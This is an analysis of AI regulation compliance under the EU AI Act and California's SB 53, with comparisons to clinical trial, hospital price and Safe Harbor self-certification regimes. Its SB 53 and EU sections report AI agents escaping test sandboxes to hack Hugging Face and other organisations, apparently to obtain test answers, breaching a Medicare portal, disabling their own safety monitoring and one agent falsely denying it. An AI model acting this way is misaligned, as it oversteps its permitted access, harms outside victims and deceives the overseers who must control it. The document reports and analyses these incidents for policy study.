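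The summary takes little work to write, but developers probably held it back because publishing it could hurt them. Several face copyright lawsuits, and a detailed list of sources would help the plaintiffs. New York employers with bad bias audits have a similar reason not to publish them. Open-source teams that already disclose their data lose nothing by summarising it, which would explain why they were the first to publish. In the White House study, by contrast, the largest developers did best. Open Future suggests that the big providers were also in a "game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish first.

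Their behaviour changed as the date for fines approached. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all published some summaries by mid-July 2026, according to Maynard, who collected them. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after the Commission's powers began. It judged that another 20 models lacked one.

Other factors probably contributed besides fear of a fine. Developers released new models during those months and had more time to study the template, and researchers got better at finding summaries, which aren't listed in any official register. But developers had little to gain by publishing sooner, and these other factors don't explain very well why the largest ones published nothing for at least seven months and then began shortly before they could be fined.

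Many of the new summaries seem to comply in form only. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab used up to 242 checks to grade each summary, and gave mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation. Google used single documents for whole families of models, even where the models differed significantly. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did.

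These judgments come from researchers who want the summaries to be useful to copyright holders, and the AI Office could accept less. But some providers have done far better with the same template. In early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, AI Accountability Lab's running list of summaries, gave the best entry from Pleias, a small French developer, A+ for both qualities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+.

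By then the lab had found 80 summaries, twice as many as in August, but its list of models without one had grown from 20 to 46. By a simple count, roughly two-thirds of models have a summary, a share no higher than before. This count is rough because one summary can cover several models and the list of missing ones is preliminary. Coverage is also uneven within companies. Fourteen of the missing summaries are for Google models, and OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. IBM scored 95 points in the transparency index, but it has four models on the missing list and no summary that the lab could find.

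### What the AI Office has done since

The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers when talking isn't enough. Within weeks, on 24 August 2026, the AI Office used those powers to send its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it sources other than the providers.

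The Commission sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined the dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In early August, the lab in Dublin had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The timing fits the possibility that the requests prompted these three to publish, but the Commission hasn't named the recipients, so the link is unconfirmed.

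Other requests concern duties that outsiders can't observe. Some followed the Hugging Face attack and a similar incident, in which one of Anthropic's Claude models attacked three outside organisations during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office asked the most advanced providers whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of, which nobody could have determined from the companies' published documents.

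By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may struggle to make a case. The Act exempts some research activities, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers a developer's internal testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around it by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, two of the most serious known lapses by frontier developers will not count as violations of the Act, so its fines will not apply to them.

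## How have frontier developers behaved under California's SB 53?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by early December there was no publicly known request for a penalty under it. Developers may have obeyed the law, or the state may have missed or tolerated violations. Developers may also have read their duties so narrowly that a violation is hard to prove, or their most worrying conduct may have fallen outside the law. The explanation matters because higher fines can deter violations, but they can't clarify a vague rule or extend it to conduct it doesn't cover.

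### Who has published a framework?

Publishing a safety framework has been the easy part of complying with SB 53. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks just before the law took effect. They were the same twelve that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, so SB 53 did not prompt the first versions.

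Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this list, because California keeps no register of the companies that must publish a framework. Magic, for example, probably earns too little to count as a "large" developer, the category that must publish one. Null compliance matters less in California than in New York, though, because only a few companies can afford to train a model that SB 53 covers.

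SB 53 has changed the form of developers' safety frameworks more than their number. In December 2025 Anthropic, which had endorsed the law, announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). Anthropic was the first major developer to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the framework, Anthropic explains how it evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

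A developer with two documents can put the promises it is sure to keep in the legally enforceable one and its more ambitious promises in the one it can drop. A developer might reasonably want this, since a company that faces penalties for every broken promise will promise less. But a reader who finds a strong commitment on a developer's website has to work out whether it is legally binding. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary document.

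### How the frameworks change

The evidence so far is less reassuring than TensorFeed's further argument that a developer can't quietly retract commitments in the document it writes for the statute. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and compared each commitment in one version with its counterpart in the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

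In their accounts, the companies clearly identified 36% of material changes. They partly identified another 34%, for instance by naming a type of commitment without explaining how it had changed, and left out the other 30%. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

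Companies differ in how they announce revisions. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision that shows every edit. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with an altered one at the same web address or under the same version label.

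These figures don't measure compliance with SB 53, because many of the revisions came before the law took effect and some of the companies are probably too small for the framework duty to apply. They also depend heavily on one person's judgment. An AI model did the first round of coding for 710 commitments, Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually, and no other person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed fairly well, but they could share the same mistakes.

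The study shows that SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for a revision, but not to list what it changed. A company could explain its reasons honestly and comply fully with the law without readers learning that it had removed a particular safeguard.

Anthropic's compliance framework includes an itemised list of changes, which is more than the law requires. The list covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the document. The attorney general could demand the old texts. Anyone else would need a saved copy to check the list against them, or to find out what Anthropic was legally bound to do in February 2026.

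Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of the transparency reports that developers must publish with new models. SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in a longer document such as a system card, the safety report that leading developers already published with their models. It is easy to see whether a system card exists, but OpenAI's critics discovered in February that it is much harder to judge whether the card shows that the developer kept its promises.

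### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks. For such models, the framework calls for special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

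The two sides disagreed about when the framework requires the safeguards. The Midas Project thought that high cybersecurity risk was enough. OpenAI replied that they are required only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safety report published with the model, which describes high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, was meant to clarify it.

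Even on its own reading, OpenAI could not be sure that the condition wasn't met. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had therefore written the promise, interpreted it when the model came out, chosen the tests and judged the results, all of which SB 53 allows.

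Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him and criticised OpenAI for not updating its plan before the release. OpenAI could probably have avoided the legal risk just by adding a few words to one sentence, publishing a justification and accepting some criticism.

OpenAI had little to gain by knowingly breaking the law, which makes it less likely that it did. A company that saw the problem in advance would surely have edited the sentence in its framework. This also means the duty to follow a framework mainly catches developers that are careless about their own wording. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little.

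OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the release has since come to light, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI broke its framework or only read it narrowly. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which gives that party a reason to write clearly. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, and only a lawsuit by the attorney general could settle whether one applies.

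### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. The AI agents escaped the test environment, which was meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a California State Assembly hearing.

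Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It has said it learned of their escape only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared these four kinds with what was publicly known in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report. The table follows their analysis.

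| Kind of incident | What the law also requires | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception by a model against its developer | Three conditions, discussed below | Unclear |

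The third row is the most surprising, since hundreds of agents had escaped from their developer and attacked another company for days.

To qualify as deception, the incident had to meet three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The agents got round the controls, but they may just have been using every available means to complete their task, and the public accounts in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI.

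Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to see whether the models would use deception to escape. By contrast, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, since the exclusion covers only tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour. KQED also describes a test of that kind, in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system and sent a message back because a researcher had challenged it to.

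Third, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make a future catastrophe somewhat worse, so if that were enough to meet the condition, it would exclude very little.

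There is a reasonable argument that the attack did reveal a material increase in risk. It combined two of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, although on a much smaller scale than the law describes. OpenAI's own description is hard to reconcile with the opposite view, since the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times.

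California officials have nonetheless taken the narrower view. Pho reported that, at the legislature's hearing on 10 August, they said the attack had not met the reporting threshold. Their statement makes a penalty for failing to report very unlikely, because the attorney general would have to contradict other state officials, though it isn't a court ruling. The hearing's background paper summarised the duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and didn't mention deception.

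Under the state's interpretation, OpenAI did not break the reporting rule, so raising the maximum fine from $1 million to $1 billion would have made no difference. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but doesn't think the work is finished.

A compulsory report might not have given the state much information anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary account probably contained more than that, but it left unclear how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. That last question later became central to California's lawsuit.

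### What developers disclosed without being required to

Even if the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, the company may have wanted to warn others, and it had little chance of keeping its role secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. If Hugging Face had traced the agents to OpenAI before OpenAI came forward, OpenAI's reputation would have suffered much more. The potential loss from exposure gives a developer a strong reason to confess when an outside victim has the evidence, but a much weaker one when the only evidence is in the developer's own records.

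After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. A badly configured test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after the announcement. The timing suggests that one developer's admission can lead others to check their records. OpenAI's admission may also have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose, because a second company with the same problem attracts less attention than the first.

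In July KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from the others didn't mean they had none. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a Reuters story of 18 September, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Meta had also said by mid-November that its systems had broken into places they shouldn't have.

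Voluntary disclosure can also come very late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as unacceptable. OpenAI may have discovered the breach only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack. If so, even a strict reporting deadline that ran from discovery, as California's does, might not have helped much.

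By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may not be counts of the same thing, and many of the 80 may have been trivial. But according to NPR, California said the larger figure exceeded both what OpenAI had made public and what outside researchers had found. Even a company that discloses far more than the law requires may therefore reveal only a small part of what it knows.

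Some later cases look closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face attack did. In October, OpenAI described internal agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent in following routine instructions, but that it had no satisfying explanation. This behavior seems to meet the first condition, and OpenAI wasn't running a test meant to provoke the deception. Whether the case demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk is again a matter of judgment, and OpenAI makes that judgment first.

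Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't find out what OpenAI decided. The state's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027. If it contains no incidents, readers will know that no developer thought it had to report one, but not how many events developers considered and decided to leave out.

On 24 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). OpenAI may have changed its mind after seeing what its models could do. It also had commercial reasons to want a broader duty, since it was already publishing incidents and a new rule would make its competitors do the same.

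The request came a week before the legislature's regular session ended, which left little time to pass anything. No amendment to the reporting rule was known by early December, and a new legislature convenes on 7 December. NPR reports that major AI companies have signed a non-binding agreement, organised by the White House, to develop AI responsibly.

### California's lawsuit

Although SB 53 didn't require a report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack on OpenAI's part in early September. He mentioned state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights at the time, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item that relays a Politico report. Bonta already had some unusual leverage over OpenAI because, when he cleared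 its restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

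OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

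The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The first page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and the introduction doesn't mention SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), which gives a fuller account of the claims, also lists only unfair competition and public nuisance. This doesn't completely rule out a role for SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other laws. But the reported penalties are those of the Unfair Competition Law, $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and none of the coverage mentions a request for an SB 53 penalty.

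One allegation in California's lawsuit against OpenAI closely resembles a violation of SB 53, which forbids developers from breaking their published frameworks. The state's Attorney General claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, says these policies included the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

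The size of the fines doesn't explain why the state would leave SB 53 out, since it could have asked for penalties under both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law. A single SB 53 violation can cost up to $1 million, as much as 400 Unfair Competition Law violations at $2,500 each. If a court treated each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the Unfair Competition Law penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached, as California courts have sometimes done.

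A more likely explanation is that a violation of SB 53 would be harder to prove. The state would have to show which document counted as OpenAI's legal framework in July, since OpenAI had apparently split its policies in two that May, and that a specific promise in that document was clear enough to break. If the state relied instead on the ban on misleading statements, OpenAI could argue that its assurances were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. Courts have also been interpreting that law for decades, but none has yet interpreted SB 53.

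The older laws offer better remedies too. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, either could matter much more than a capped fine. A court order to stop testing would also have far more effect than a $1 million penalty on the developer in the earlier example, which wouldn't delay a $20 million launch to avoid that penalty.

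OpenAI has already paused training of its most capable models once without an order. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that the company announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Six days is too short to show much about whether OpenAI would accept a delay long enough to lose customers to a rival.

California had an obvious financial reason to go easy on Anthropic and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue one of them anyway should raise other developers' estimates of the chance of a sanction. They have less reason to raise their estimates for SB 53 in particular, because they could conclude that the state will sue over a public disaster whatever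 a developer's framework promises, but will not penalize a violation of the framework that gets little public attention.

The suit may also affect how much developers are willing to disclose. OpenAI's admission of 80 losses of control became one of the most damaging facts in the complaint, and Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A rival's lawyers might well advise it to look less closely or write less down. But the state is also suing OpenAI for what it allegedly withheld, so withholding information is also risky once an investigation has begun. Until then, a developer whose incidents have left no victim with evidence still has more to lose by reporting them than by keeping quiet.

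## What happened in other fields where firms certify themselves and fines are rare?

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, too short a time to show whether compliance under a weak penalty tends to rise or fall. Drug companies, hospitals, data firms and manufacturers have worked under comparable rules for much longer. Clinical trial reporting is the best-documented case, because anyone can look up a trial and see whether its results are late.

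### Clinical trial results

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain drug and medical device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, generally within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The sponsor, usually a company, university or public agency, enters the details that determine whether the law covers the trial. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation called the Final Rule settled most of these disagreements in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

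The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor for every day a trial is late. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the maximum as $14,724 per trial per day, so a sponsor that is a year late on one trial could owe about $5.4 million.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, The Lancet, 2020) covered the whole registry instead of a sample. The researchers wrote software that applied the Final Rule's criteria to all 316,342 registered trials, left out those with an official extension, and found 4,209 that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The on-time share had been flat since July 2018.

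Many violations were mild. Half of all trials had reported within 424 days, 59 days after the deadline. But DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by the time of their study, and they found no public record of enforcement under the Final Rule.

In *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007 on Clinical Trial Reporting Compliance*, Long and Fox used DeVito's data to extend the count to 13,914 trials due by September 2022. The table includes an earlier study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, as a baseline. The on-time share for 2022 is calculated from Long and Fox's totals because their published figure of 56.5% is the on-time share of reported trials, not of all trials due.

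| Trials | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| Ended 2008 to 2012, before the Final Rule | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Due by September 2022 | 41.5% | 73.5% |

The share reported on time roughly tripled between the first two rows, although nobody was fined in either period. The true rise was smaller, because the earlier study relied on a guess about which trials the law covered and included some that it didn't. Still, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh describes a before-and-after study he co-wrote that also found better reporting after 2017. Clearer rules seem to have improved reporting even without fines.

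Legal mandates also seem to increase reporting of clinical trial results even when nobody enforces the fines, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. It found results in the registry for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% in another study of trials under a federal mandate. But the two groups of trials differ in other ways, including who sponsors them.

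After the Final Rule, the share of trials with results reported on time stopped improving. The share with results reported at all kept rising for a time, perhaps partly because sponsors had more time to clear old trials, but it has not clearly risen since. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement, though its method may differ from DeVito's.

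### Who reports on time?

Some sponsors report on time far more often than others. DeVito and colleagues divided sponsors into four groups by how many trials they had registered. After adjusting for other characteristics, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high in the most experienced group as in the least experienced. The odds for industry sponsors were three times those for universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Tidmarsh attributes the big companies' better record to their regulatory departments, which already handle this kind of paperwork, so in the basic model these companies have a low cost of complying.

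Once a trial is overdue, though, industry sponsors are more likely than others to leave it unreported. Universities may often be late because nobody did the paperwork, but a company whose staff could easily have met the deadline may have decided not to publish. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, has accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. DeVito and colleagues did not compare favourable results with unfavourable ones, so their data can't confirm that accusation, but suppression would match the behaviour of New York employers that paid for bias audits and never posted them.

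### Why has the FDA fined nobody?

The FDA first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and a fine may follow after another 30 days. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013. By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices, the first from April 2021, and listed no fines for them. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026) reports that the agency sent two more letters in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

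Campaigners from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored them. The FDA (2024) refused both requests in a letter, explaining that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, the agency would then have to gather evidence, choose witnesses and argue before a judge, and the sponsor could appeal twice. The agency prefers to use its limited staff on violations that endanger patients more directly.

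It also argued that the notices work, since all five sponsors that had received a formal notice by December 2023 had resolved the matter. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Califf led the FDA when it sent the letter, so this is largely the agency judging its own policy. But it is plausible that a sponsor will act after getting a personal letter from the FDA. The weakness is that few sponsors get one. DeVito and colleagues counted 2,487 trials in breach by September 2019, more than ten times the number of preliminary notices sent in 13 years.

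The notices seem to have had little effect on everyone else. Long and Fox, who work for an industry consultancy, found that on-time reporting rose from 40.7% before the first formal notice to 42.3% afterwards. They suggest the notice may have caused the rise, but their annual figures fell from 40.9% in 2021 to 37.5% in 2022, so any effect was probably small or short-lived.

The agency also reported that more than 430 inspections had found few violations, which seems inconsistent with a registry where most trials are late. Inspectors probably visit an unusual set of sponsors, many of whom fix a late report as soon as somebody asks. The FDA also sees confidential extensions and results awaiting publication that outsiders may miss, but this is a less likely explanation because DeVito and colleagues counted results under review as reported and left out the doubtful cases. Fewer than 5% of the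 agency's preliminary notices came from inspections or complaints. The rest came mainly from staff searching the data, as the researchers had done.

Publicly tracking overdue trials hasn't solved the problem either. DeVito's group built a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor, and the Bennett Institute was still updating it in November 2026 (*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*). UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* describes a campaign that used this data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months, but this could have happened without the campaign. The FDA took a similar approach on 30 March 2026, when it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers.

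### Hospital prices

Since January 2021, US hospitals have had to publish their prices in two forms. One is a large data file with the price of every item and service, including the rates negotiated with each insurer. The other is a display where patients can look up the prices of 300 common services, and an online price estimator meets this requirement. Each hospital prepares its own files, and since July 2024 it has also had to affirm that the data file is accurate and complete.

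The maximum fine was initially $300 a day, about $110,000 a year, which is trivial for a large hospital. In 2022 the government raised the maximum for the largest hospitals to $5,500 a day, about $2 million a year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, imposed the first fines in June 2022, on two hospitals in Georgia. By the end of 2024 it had fined fewer than 20 of roughly 6,000 hospitals. Like the FDA, it normally starts with a warning, and most hospitals that receive one correct the problem.

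Estimates of hospitals' compliance with the same rule vary widely. Haque and colleagues searched the websites of more than 5,000 hospitals for a 2022 paper in JAMA. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a campaign group, has repeatedly checked samples of up to 2,000 hospitals against a long list of requirements. CMS officials published results from their agency's website reviews in 2023, and the health department's inspector general examined 100 hospitals for a November 2024 report.

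| Who checked | When | Share of hospitals that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | Early 2021 | 27% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Mid-2021 | 5.6% |
| Haque and colleagues | Second half of 2021 | 5.7% |
| CMS | Autumn 2022 | 70% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Early 2023 | 24.5% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Early 2024 | 34.5% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Late 2024 | 21.1% |
| Inspector general | Published November 2024 | 54% (estimate for all hospitals) |

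Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a pass. CMS's reviews asked whether a hospital's website met basic criteria for each of the two forms. The campaigners failed a hospital for any shortcoming, including a file with many blank prices. A blank can be a violation, but it can also mean the hospital has no agreed rate with that insurer for that service, and a reader can't always tell which. The hospitals' trade association has rejected the group's method for reasons like this.

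Counting hospitals as compliant only if they meet every requirement also lowers the compliance rate sharply. If a rule has ten independent requirements and hospitals meet each one 95% of the time, only 60% of hospitals meet all ten. A journalist could truthfully report either 95% or 60% as the compliance rate.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same people do the checking, and both series show clear improvement from 2021 to 2023. Higher fines and the first fines actually imposed may have contributed, but hospitals also had two more years to build their files. The campaigners' figure then fell from 34.5% to 21.1% after the government introduced a compulsory format in July 2024. Some hospitals may have become less open, while others may have published the same information as before and failed a stricter test.

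Hospitals also met the duty to display prices for patients more often than the duty to publish a data file. Haque and colleagues found that about 29% had an adequate display but not an adequate file, while about 14% had only the file. A price estimator is useful to patients and gives competitors little information. The data file lets every insurer see what its rivals pay, which could cost a hospital far more in its next negotiation than a fine of $300 a day.

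### Safe Harbor

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive this data by joining a scheme called Safe Harbor. Each year, a company declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles, such as telling people how it would use their data. It also said so in its public privacy policy. The department added the company to a public list but did little to check the declaration.

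The legal mechanism resembles the one in SB 53. Joining was voluntary, but a company that broke its published promise was deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take it to court. The FTC generally couldn't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it could obtain an order against the company and seek a fine if the company broke that order.

In 2008 Galexia, an Australian consultancy, compared the department's list with the companies' own websites. Only 1,109 of the 1,597 entries were current members after Galexia removed duplicates, lapsed memberships and the like. Of these, 348 (31%) met the basic requirements of the seventh principle, which says that people must have an accessible, affordable way to pursue a complaint. Galexia concentrated on this principle because a reader can check it from a company's privacy policy, unlike the company's internal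 handling of data. By Galexia's standard, at most 31% of members complied with all seven principles, and the share may have been much lower.

Galexia also found 206 companies that falsely claimed to be members. By 2013 its count had risen to 427, but membership had roughly tripled in the meantime, so false claims had become rarer relative to genuine ones.

The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the scheme began, and had brought 39 by the time it ended. Most were against companies that claimed to be members but had never joined or had let their membership lapse. These cases are easy to prove because the FTC only has to compare a company's website with the membership list. A few cases concerned how companies had handled people's data, and these were part of larger privacy cases against companies such as Google and Facebook. A company that kept its membership up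 to date but ignored the principles therefore ran little risk.

The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance. It said that self-certification was permissible but reliable only if the state could effectively supervise companies and detect violations. The replacement, Privacy Shield, required the Commerce Department to check a company's privacy policy before listing it and to follow up with companies whose membership had lapsed. The department later added spot checks of about 30 companies a month. The same court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, again mainly because of surveillance, and the Data Privacy Framework replaced it in 2023.

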